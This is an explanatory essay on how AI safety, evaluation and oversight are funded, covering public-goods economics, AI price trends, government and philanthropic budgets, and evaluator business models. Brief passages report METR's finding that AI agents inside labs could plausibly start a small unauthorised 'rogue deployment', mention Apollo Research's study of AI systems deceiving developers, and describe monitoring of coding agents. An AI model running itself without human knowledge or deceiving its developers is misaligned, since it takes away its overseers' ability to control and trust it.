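# How to pay for AI safety and oversight when AI makes other goods nearly free

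## Why cheap production can leave safety work unpaid for

The cost of producing each piece of code, text or analysis with artificial intelligence (AI) has fallen steeply year after year. People still have to check whether the output is right, find out what the systems can do, and supervise both the systems and the companies that build them. This work costs money, and much of its benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Economists have long studied the same problem in lighthouses, bridges and national defence, and their theory of public goods is the usual starting point for asking who could pay for AI safety and oversight.

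Verification means finding out whether a particular output or claim is correct. Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves, usually with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or trials. Oversight means continuing supervision of AI systems and their developers, with power to correct them. "Checking" covers all three, and "safety work" means checking plus the research that makes AI systems safer.

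People disagree about where the money should come from. Some expect the problem to disappear because AI will make checking cheap too. Others look to governments, or to customers, insurers and the courts. Still others want users and producers to fund checking together as a commons, in the tradition of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. If checking stays slow while other work speeds up, its relative price will rise, which economists call the Baumol effect.

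### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the price of AI output

A fixed cost stays the same however many units a producer sells, while marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Training a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code, is a fixed cost. The marginal cost of answering a question is only the electricity and chip time it uses. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, which is a word or part of one. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million output tokens would cost between one and twenty cents, not counting chip time.

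Outsiders can seldom observe a developer's marginal cost, but they can observe prices. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the company's budget model of July 2026, which cost $1. This sixtyfold fall understates the change because the later model is far more capable. A better measure is the price of the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI tracked this price on six benchmarks and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 exceeded it for 12 cents.

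*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fell more slowly than Epoch AI found, by roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimates differ partly because the paper covers a different period and includes more models. They also differ because the paper measures the price of running a whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI measures the price of tokens, and recent models often "reason" at length and so use many more tokens per answer. The slower rate is the better guide to what a piece of work costs, since a buyer pays for every token used to produce the finished answer. The paper's estimate for software engineering is shaky because it rests on thirteen data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that prices did not fall at all.

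In the same study, however, the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If the price of a token falls by a factor of ten, but the next small gain in performance needs a hundred times as many tokens, the best available answer costs ten times more than before. So spending per task at the frontier may well climb even as a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. This affects evaluators directly, because the models that most need testing are the newest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on a typical model had stayed flat or risen, with some runs of one software benchmark reaching thousands of dollars.

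### Four kinds of good

Whether a seller can recover a fixed cost depends on two properties of the good. A good is excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. It is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* describes the four combinations of these properties, and safety work includes examples of all four.

| Kind of good | Excludable? | Rivalrous? | Ordinary example | Example from safety work |
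|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Food | An audit of one company's product |
| Club good | Yes | No | A film in a cinema | A members-only database of AI incidents |
| Common-pool resource | No | Yes | Fish stocks | A reviewer's time, where anyone may submit work |
| Public good | No | No | National defence | A published test suite |

An audit is private because the auditor's hours go to one client and the client can keep the report to itself. It can still benefit other people by stopping a faulty product from reaching them. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. A reviewer's time is a common-pool resource only when anyone can submit work for review, as in a public software project that accepts outside contributions. Inside a company, the employer decides what the reviewer reads, so the time is an ordinary private good.

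These boundaries can move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology has made it practical to exclude non-subscribers. Similarly, the builder of a test suite can publish it, which makes it a public good, or keep it on a server and charge developers for access, which makes it a club good. Even a published suite is not perfectly non-rivalrous, because once a developer trains a model on the test questions, that model's score becomes a less reliable measure of its ability for everyone who uses the score.

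### Samuelson's condition and the test suite

How much of a public good should there be? The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954. For a private good, each buyer goes on buying until the last unit is worth to that buyer just what it costs to make. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the values have to be added up before anyone compares them with the cost:

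MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is the marginal benefit, or what one more unit is worth to each of n people, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis and adds a proviso about taxes, which becomes relevant later. Economists use "underprovision" to mean supply below the level that meets the condition.

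In a hypothetical case, a suite of safety tests would cost $10 million to build and nothing to copy, and each of twenty developers would get $2 million of value from it. The suite would be worth $40 million to them together, four times its cost, but no developer would build it alone because that would mean spending $10 million to gain $2 million.

To illustrate the marginal condition, suppose the suite comes in modules that cost $1 million each. The first module is worth $350,000 to each developer, and the value falls in even steps to $50,000 for the tenth, for a total of the $2 million. The tenth module is worth $50,000 to each of the twenty developers, or $1 million altogether, which is exactly its cost. An eleventh would be worth only about $17,000 to each developer and $333,000 altogether, so the builder should stop at ten. A developer deciding only for itself would not buy even the first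 module, because it would pay $1 million for something worth $350,000 to it.

The developers could split the cost. At $500,000 each, all twenty would come out $1.5 million ahead. But each has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. If the other nineteen are going to build and publish the suite regardless, the twentieth gains $1.5 million by joining them and $2 million by staying out. If nobody else is building it, a developer would lose $8 million by building it alone and nothing by staying out. Staying out is also the better choice in every case in between, so each developer stays out and nobody builds the suite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a two-person version of this and identifies it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

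This argument assumes that each developer's decision has no effect on whether the others contribute. If the twenty developers sign a contract that binds no one until all have signed, a single refusal prevents the suite from being funded and costs the refuser $1.5 million, so each has a reason to sign. The theory therefore shows that developers need an arrangement that makes each contribution depend on the others, not that they can never fund a shared good voluntarily. Under such an arrangement, however, any one of the twenty can hold out for a smaller share, and each has a reason to understate what the suite is worth to it. A government that tried to tax every developer in proportion to its benefit would face the same problem, because it cannot observe those benefits and the developers have no interest in revealing them.

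### What to charge for something that costs nothing to copy

Suppose somebody builds the suite, keeps it on a server and charges each developer $500,000 for access. Twenty fees cover the $10 million cost. A university that would get $50,000 of value from the suite won't pay that fee. Giving it access would cost nobody anything, so the fee loses $50,000 of value to recover money the builder has already spent.

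Economists debated this problem for much of the twentieth century, mostly in relation to bridges and public utilities. In 1938, Hotelling argued in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (reprinted 1990) that welfare is greatest when everything sells at marginal cost. An uncrowded bridge can carry one more car at almost no cost, but a toll turns away drivers who would benefit from crossing, but by less than the toll. Hotelling therefore called toll bridges inefficient and wanted taxes to cover the cost of the bridge itself. On this view, the test suite should be free to everyone, including the university, and public money should cover the $10 million.

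Ronald Coase replied in 1946 by proposing multi-part pricing, summarized in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). The customer pays one sum towards the fixed cost and then marginal cost for each unit. A household might pay a connection charge and then a low rate for each unit of electricity. This requires no tax, and the customer still sees the true cost of using a little more. Coase restated his case in *The Theory of Public Utility Pricing and Its Application* (1970), objecting that marginal-cost pricing with a subsidy removes a valuable test. When customers must cover the total cost, planners eventually learn whether a project was worth building, and they forecast better because they know they will find out. Coase also expected subsidies to favour state enterprise and centralized operation. Taxes also distort choices elsewhere in the economy, and people who never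 cross the bridge pay for those who do.

Coase's remedy works less well for a test suite than for an electricity connection. When marginal cost is zero, a two-part price reduces to a flat access fee, here $500,000, which still excludes the university. The builder could offer universities a discount, which works as long as developers cannot pose as universities. But Coase argued from cases in which the fixed cost belongs to an identifiable customer, such as the cost of a delivery to a single household. The suite's entire $10 million cost is common to all its users, and the Fraser Institute concedes that multi-part pricing does not solve the problem of dividing common costs among customers.

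The objection about forecasting is harder to dismiss. A government that pays for test suites out of taxes has to find out which ones are worth having. If it asks developers, they will praise any suite they don't have to pay for. Once access is free, revenue no longer distinguishes a useless suite from an excellent one. But the market test measures only what a suite is worth to paying customers. If the tests also protect people who will never license them, the suite may be worth building even if it finds too few customers.

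Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. In *Financing a Nationalized Monopoly*, Torregrosa (1998) considered the case where two-part prices are impractical and the alternative is average-cost pricing, a single price that spreads the total cost over all the units sold. In Torregrosa's model, a government can choose a tax subsidy that works better than average-cost pricing, even though the tax distorts. The model does not show that governments would choose such a subsidy, and Coase's doubts were largely about what governments would do. Bergstrom also notes that Samuelson's condition holds in its simple form only if taxes do not distort. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy $1.30, the suite would have to be worth $13 million to justify public money. A suite worth $40 million easily meets that requirement, but one worth $11 million would not.

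### How competition shrinks the money for voluntary safety work

A developer could also pay for safety work out of its own surplus, without any fee or tax. The size of that surplus is simple to write down:

surplus = (price − marginal cost) × units sold − fixed cost

If a developer spends $300 million on training a model and then sells 100 million units of output at $5 each, with a marginal cost of $1, it earns $400 million over marginal cost and has $100 million left after paying for the training. If a rival then forces the price down by a fifth, to $4, the developer loses the entire $100 million it could have used to fund safety work. If the price falls to marginal cost, the developer cannot even recover the cost of training.

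Economists had the same worry about railways and heavy industry long ago. According to Hovenkamp, in *United States Competition Policy in Crisis*, early neoclassical economists concluded that competition among firms with large fixed costs was bound to be "ruinous", because it pushed prices down to marginal cost and left too little to pay off the investment. The debate ended in the early 1930s, when Joan Robinson and Edward Chamberlin developed models in which firms sell differentiated products. A firm whose product differs from its rivals' keeps some power over its price. Safety work is itself largely a fixed cost. A rival that skips it can win customers by charging less, unless customers can see the difference and will pay for it.

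This squeeze depends on the margin between price and marginal cost, so a falling price alone does not prove that it is under way. In the example, if the price had dropped from $5 to $4 because marginal cost dropped from $1 to zero, the surplus would still be $100 million. Gundlach and colleagues provide one of the few estimates relevant to that margin. They compared price declines across all models with those among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Since any company with the hardware can offer such a model, they expect it to sell at little markup, and they interpret a faster price fall among the other models as a sign of shrinking margins. On graduate-level science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among the open-weight ones. On competition mathematics, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. The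 error ranges are wide and overlap, and better algorithms, contributing about 3-fold a year, seem to have mattered more than competition. On this evidence, most of the fall in AI prices up to late 2025 came from cheaper production, and thinner margins played a smaller and uncertain part.

Open-weight models may affect how large margins are more than whether they grow or shrink. They limit what anyone can charge for a similarly capable model, and their developers may earn nothing when other companies sell the output. *Photons = Tokens* lists this kind of competition among the causes of falling prices and cites the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which released a near-frontier model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the prevailing cost.

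The most capable models are still distinct enough to sell for much more than small ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives typical prices of $5 per million input tokens for a frontier model and 20 cents for a small one, a 25-fold spread. Some of this must reflect higher running costs, so the spread doesn't measure profit. The paper recommends sending routine requests to the cheap model and keeping the expensive one for hard requests, since on most real requests the models differ much less in quality than in price. Customers who do this shift their spending to the models where margins are likely to be thinnest. If cheaper tokens bring in enough new business, thin margins can still add up to a large surplus, but nothing obliges a developer to spend it on safety.

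### AI safety as a global public good

Public goods theory may also apply to AI safety as a whole, across borders. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions conclude that it does, with qualifications. A low risk of AI catastrophe resembles a stable climate because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Developers bear the costs of safety measures themselves but cannot capture the benefits, so markets may supply too little safety. Governments are likewise tempted to free ride on one another. The argument is conceptual, drawing on climate, health and nuclear policy, and does not measure how far spending on AI safety falls short.

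The paper distinguishes three ways contributions can combine, each with different consequences for funding. Shared standards for assessing safety work only if many contributors take part. Monitoring depends on its weakest link, since an unsafe system built anywhere can do harm everywhere, which is a reason to spend money where capacity is poorest. A technical breakthrough needs to happen only once for everyone to adopt it, so a single determined payer may be enough. The paper also borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", meaning members who gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. In the test-suite example, a single developer that valued the suite at $12 million would fund it even if the other nineteen paid nothing. A powerful state might do the same for AI safety.

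Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the public-good label fits badly in several places. Safe AI may be a public good, but the resources and tools needed to produce it often are not. Computing power, research money and skilled people are rivalrous and excludable, and a company can keep a safety tool as a trade secret. Safety research also tends to advance what AI systems can do, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for seeing how a model works internally help its supervisors, but may also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset will hesitate to give such methods away. Monitoring tools, test protocols and incident-response procedures are more promising candidates for shared funding because they are easier to separate from capabilities.

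Calling safety a global good that everyone is responsible for can also cause political problems. It can blur the particular responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules drawn up elsewhere will slow their own development. The label could also reduce private spending, because a company has less reason to make safety advances if it expects to pay for them alone and then have to share them.

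## Who pays for AI safety work today, and how much

Public figures on AI safety spending are scarce. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) made one of the few estimates of the world total, at less than $400 million a year for alignment. Fox defines "alignment" broadly, as any research that makes powerful AI systems easier to control or less likely to cause a catastrophe. Venture capitalists invested $131.5 billion in AI start-ups in 2024, about 330 times as much. Safety funding comes from governments, foundations and AI developers, and more recently from investors in firms that sell safety products and from those firms' customers.

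### Government institutes

Fox allowed $100 million a year for all the world's government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and pay for research into their risks. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a letter to House appropriators published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put the CAISI figure at $11.0 million and reported in June that the administration had requested $28.0 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

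Gates and Szakal say the increase in CAISI's funding would pay for tests of cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but would also help speed up AI innovation and spread American AI abroad. Counting the whole $28 million would therefore overstate safety spending.

CAISI has political support for a larger budget. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). A bipartisan discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Even if it passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

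Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and also makes grants, which it puts at more than £15 million. Its Alignment Project, an international research fund, passed £27 million in February 2026 after OpenAI pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft and others added to it, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the fund was already supporting 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round of grants to come. The £27 million therefore covers several rounds of grants and is not an annual budget.

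The European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation, pays the American nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income.

### Philanthropy

The largest recent grant to an evaluator in the public lists went to Epoch AI from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, $600,000 for computing in July, and $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centers in March, or about $26 million in total. Coefficient Giving's general grant to Epoch AI in April 2025 was $8.5 million. Comparing the two general grants may exaggerate the growth, since the October grant could be meant to last several years. Epoch AI also studies AI progress in general, so only part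 of its work is safety work.

Other donors give to several evaluators. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* justifies the organization's giving by calling basic advances in trustworthy AI a global public good.

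Philanthropic support can disappear when a donor changes priorities. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call philanthropic money for independent assessors unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

### What developers pay for

Schmidt Sciences also says the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Their internal teams may therefore account for much of the world's safety spending, but salaries and computing for safety are hard to separate from the rest of a company's research budget. For example, a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value.

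Much of the internal cost is computing time that the company could have used for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled who bears this cost. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra computing for safety must come from one or both of the others. Customers get less service now if the lab takes it from them, while cutting capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for the improvement. Gan found that a lab should take from customers alone when finishing the period of rapid progress would raise the value of their services by more than a certain threshold. Below that threshold, it should cut capability research as well.

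Under the model's baseline assumptions, safety research paid for by customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These results depend on how fast extra computing produces useful safety knowledge, which is hard to know in advance. They are estimates of what a lab could do under a regulator's limits, not measurements of what any lab spends.

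Developers also give outside evaluators computing credits and access to models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a third-party profile, puts METR's operating budget for 2025 at about $8.2 million. If METR had paid for the tokens itself, they would have cost about 5 percent of a budget that size.

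AI developers and philanthropists have also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which was set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund independently at first. Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger fund that would choose and pay assessors, with each leading developer contributing 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that companies with capital budgets of $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The smallest of those contributions would exceed METR's 2025 budget.

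Developers' direct payments to outside assessors are harder to add up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either evaluate themselves or choose the vendor that evaluates them.

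### How evaluators cover their costs

Three organizations illustrate the main ways of funding independent evaluation.

| Organization | Legal form | Main sources of money | What it sells | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors | Technical help to the European AI Office | Risk reports, model evaluations, testing software |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Investors, customers, some philanthropy | Software that monitors AI agents | Research papers, policy reports |
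| AVERI | Nonprofit | Donors | No commercial audits | Research on auditing, draft standards |

METR takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts large quantities of free tokens from them. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. An earlier policy was looser. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

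In return for donors' money, METR publishes most of what it learns. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one if the company had actively investigated. Anybody can read the report, including the four companies' competitors and governments that contributed nothing. METR also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit uses.

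Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, operated under a nonprofit sponsor until 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In Apollo Research (2026), *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, the organization said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. It then raised venture capital in a seed round, an early sale of shares, led by the investment firm 50Y. To protect its mission, it reserved some board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders.

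Apollo Research's investors are funding its products. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the main one, Watcher, which blocks unwanted actions by a customer's AI coding agents and helps the customer analyze failures. Apollo can charge for Watcher because it can withhold the service from anyone who doesn't pay. The same team also publishes research on monitoring that other companies can use for free. Philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research, which suggests that even a venture-backed evaluator does not expect sales to cover everything.

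The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works to make outside audits of AI companies routine. Its founder, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that AVERI does not want to become an auditor itself. However, it plans to run pilot audits to learn how they could work. By its launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The full budget is about $464,000 per person per year, which covers salaries and all other costs.

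Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston and an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, among AVERI's donors, and says none provides a majority of the money. The insurer has a commercial reason to give, since it writes standards for AI companies and audits could check whether its customers meet them. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts gifts from current non-executive employees of leading AI companies. Five developers have also offered it computing credits.

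### The total against AI investment

Fox's estimate of world spending starts with a figure from Stephen McAleese, who put annual research spending by philanthropists, industry and academia at no more than $176 million. Fox added $100 million for government institutes and then rounded up generously:

$176 million + $100 million + $124 million margin = $400 million

$400 million ÷ $131.5 billion = 0.3 percent

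Without the margin, the ratio would be 0.2 percent. $400 million would employ about 860 people at AVERI's planned cost per person, although researchers at leading AI companies probably cost more.

The estimate dates from March 2025. Since then, one foundation's grants to one evaluator have grown by millions of dollars, and AI investment has also changed. So 0.3 percent is a rough figure for 2024 and early 2025, and there is no comparably documented total for 2026.

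The ratio omits some spending on both AI and safety. Venture capital does not include what established technology companies spend on their own data centers. Adding one company's capital spending of $100 billion, the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, would lower the ratio from 0.3 to 0.17 percent if all of it were for AI. A safety total drawn from research budgets can miss free tokens and the computing that developers use for internal safety work. It also omits customers' routine checks, such as a bank's staff testing a chatbot before using it. If counting all this raised the safety total fivefold, to $2 billion, the ratio to 2024 venture funding would still be only 1.5 percent.

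Adding up published budgets counts some money twice, because it often passes through several organizations. OpenAI's £5.6 million, for example, is part of developers' spending and also about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. AISI also helps fund METR, so some of the British government's money could appear in both organizations' accounts. The safest method is to count each sum only where it is finally spent. An annual total should also include only one year's share of a multi-year pledge. AVERI's $7.5 million would be $3.75 million a year if it had to last the full two years.

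### How to tell whether spending is too low

Safety spending equal to 0.3 percent of AI investment does not prove underprovision. Samuelson's condition compares the benefit of the last unit of a public good with its cost, and total AI investment does not enter into it. If AI investment halved, the ratio would double to 0.6 percent with no additional safety work. Data centers also need billions of dollars of chips, while a useful safety study may need only a few researchers and a modest amount of computing.

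A list of valuable projects that nobody will fund would be better evidence, and there are signs that such projects exist. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, but that fundraising also limited its hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. AVERI was $5.5 million short of its fundraising goal at launch, and Brundage said it could hire more people with more donations. By contrast, Apollo Research reported that investors offered more than it set out to raise in its seed round.

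The organization with something to sell raised money more easily, which fits the theory. But two organizations are weak evidence for a general claim, and a fundraising gap on launch day may close later. Organizations asking for donations also have a reason to say they could use more. In a stronger test, independent experts would rank funded and rejected proposals together without knowing which were which. If many rejected proposals were as good as the funded ones, the main shortage would probably be money. If the rejected ones were much worse, the shortage would be of people or ideas, and a larger budget would achieve less.

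The alternative is to estimate the benefit directly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by Jones, notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, and spread over twenty years it would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP annually. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. Fox's total is less than 0.0004 percent of world GDP, some 2,500 times smaller than that 1 percent.

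Jones's calculation depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1 percent risk. If a program removed only a tenth of it, the benefit would be $10,000 per person, enough to justify spending about 0.5 percent of GDP a year over the same period. If researchers had no idea how to reduce the risk, the right amount to spend on a large program could be close to zero, however great the danger. A person can therefore accept Jones's value of life but reject the conclusion because they doubt that spending reduces the risk.

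Break-even analysis deals with this uncertainty by calculating how much a program would have to reduce risk to repay its cost, rather than estimating how much it will reduce risk. The research organization RAND applied this method to a large US research program on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a discussion page about the study, RAND asked whether the investment "could be justified" under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In a related report of October 2025, RAND asked what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost.

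The arithmetic can be shown with invented numbers. Let C be a program's annual cost, L the loss from a catastrophe, B any other benefit, such as faster adoption of AI that people have reason to trust, and r the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe. The program breaks even when

r × L + B = C

If the program costs $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the program must lower the annual probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point to break even, assuming it has no other benefit. If more trustworthy AI were also worth $4 billion a year to the economy, a reduction of 0.3 points would be enough. Someone who puts the annual probability at 0.1 percent should reject the program in both cases, because even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost. If they put it at 5 percent, they have to judge whether the research could remove a tenth of the risk,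 or about a sixteenth if the economic benefit is real.

The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but they still have to supply their own estimates of the risk and of how much research can reduce it. It also gives a result only for the program as a whole. A $10 billion program might easily repay its cost even if its last billion achieved almost nothing, so to find the right size, an analyst would have to repeat the calculation for each additional billion, as with the modules of the test suite.

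## Does AI make checking as cheap as making?

If checking gets cheaper as fast as AI output does, today's small safety budgets will buy more checking every year, and the shortage of money will matter less. But if checking still depends on a limited supply of experts, they will cover a shrinking share of what AI produces. Evidence from 2026 supports each prediction for some kinds of work.

### The case that checking gets cheap too

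Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, and trying the primes in order, has to test 23 of them before reaching 89. Confirming that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Programmers and mathematicians have tools that exploit this difference. An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Writing the test or the rules takes skilled work, but after that each check uses only computing time.

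AI can also check work that no fixed rule can grade. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that independently carry out multi-step tasks on the web. An AI model graded the coding agents against rubrics for less than $4 per 300 tasks, while the runs cost $166 to $689, so grading cost at most 2.4 percent as much as a run.

Benchmarks contain mistakes too, and AI can look for them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI audit at about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each task at $100 an hour would charge $12,500. This compares only prices, and the expert and the AI might not find the same mistakes.

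These costs should keep falling, because the checker is also an AI model and gets cheaper as AI does. Suppose a piece of code costs $1 to generate and 2 cents to check. If AI prices fall tenfold, it costs 10 cents to generate and 0.2 cents to check. If the volume of code then rises a hundredfold, total spending on both code and checks rises tenfold. Checking still adds only 2% to the cost of generating the code, so a producer that could afford to check everything at the start still can. The main expense left to fund would be the fixed cost of tests, rubrics and formal rules, which AI can also help write.

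### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the costs of making and checking will move apart. Their model gives each task a cost to automate:

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is knowledge that a company keeps to itself. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost for a person to verify the result is

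c_H = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's experience. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can foresee how a plan will turn out without waiting for the outcome, unless the expert's wage rises even faster. Computing power does not appear in this formula.

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 2, on a scale where a beginner scores 1. For a piece of code whose tests finish in six minutes, or 0.1 hours, verification costs

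$100 × 0.1 / 2 = $5

For a plan to enter a foreign market, the company may find out only after a year, or about 2,000 working hours, whether the advice was good:

$100 × 2,000 / 2 = $100,000

Catalini and colleagues compare each cost with a budget, B, the most anyone would pay to verify the task. If the company would pay up to $20 to verify the code and $20,000 to verify the plan, it will verify the code but not the plan. It may well use the plan anyway, because an AI system can draft one for very little. Legal liability for bad outcomes would raise B.

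An expert might read the plan in ten hours and charge $1,000. The model arrives at $100,000 because it counts the whole year, since the expert remains answerable for a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. That is a sensible way to price a guarantee, but it overstates the price of an opinion. Companies often settle for an opinion, which costs far less than the formula implies but leaves them less certain.

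The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share that people can afford to verify:

Δm = m_A − m_H

If AI can cheaply do eight tasks out of ten and people can afford to verify five, the gap is 0.3. AI can then cheaply do at least three tasks that nobody can afford to verify. The number could be as high as five, because the two tasks AI can't yet do cheaply might be among the five that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen as computing power grows and AI can do more tasks cheaply.

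They also expect m_H to fall as experts lose experience. In their model people gain experience by doing routine work, lose some of it every year, and eventually level off at

S = (routine work + simulated practice) / yearly rate of loss

If a junior lawyer does 1,000 hours of routine work a year and loses 10 percent of their experience annually, that experience will level off at the equivalent of 10,000 hours. If AI does half of the routine work, the level drops to 5,000 hours and the cost of verification doubles at the same wage. Simulated practice could make up the difference, but somebody would have to pay for it, whereas employers used to get this training as a by-product of work they needed anyway.

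Part of the pessimism comes from how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a check can be reduced to a measurable procedure, such as passing an automated test, they count it as execution, which AI does cheaply. "Verification" then covers only the checking that remains, so it almost has to stay expensive. How much checking remains is an empirical question that can't be answered from the cost curves alone.

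### When AI checks the work of AI

In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let AI do the verifying. The cost becomes the lower of two amounts:

c_H = min(w × t / S, ξ / K)

Since ξ is a constant, the second amount falls as computing power grows, as the optimists expect. The objection is that an AI checker may share the weaknesses of the AI whose work it checks, in which case people will trust results they shouldn't.

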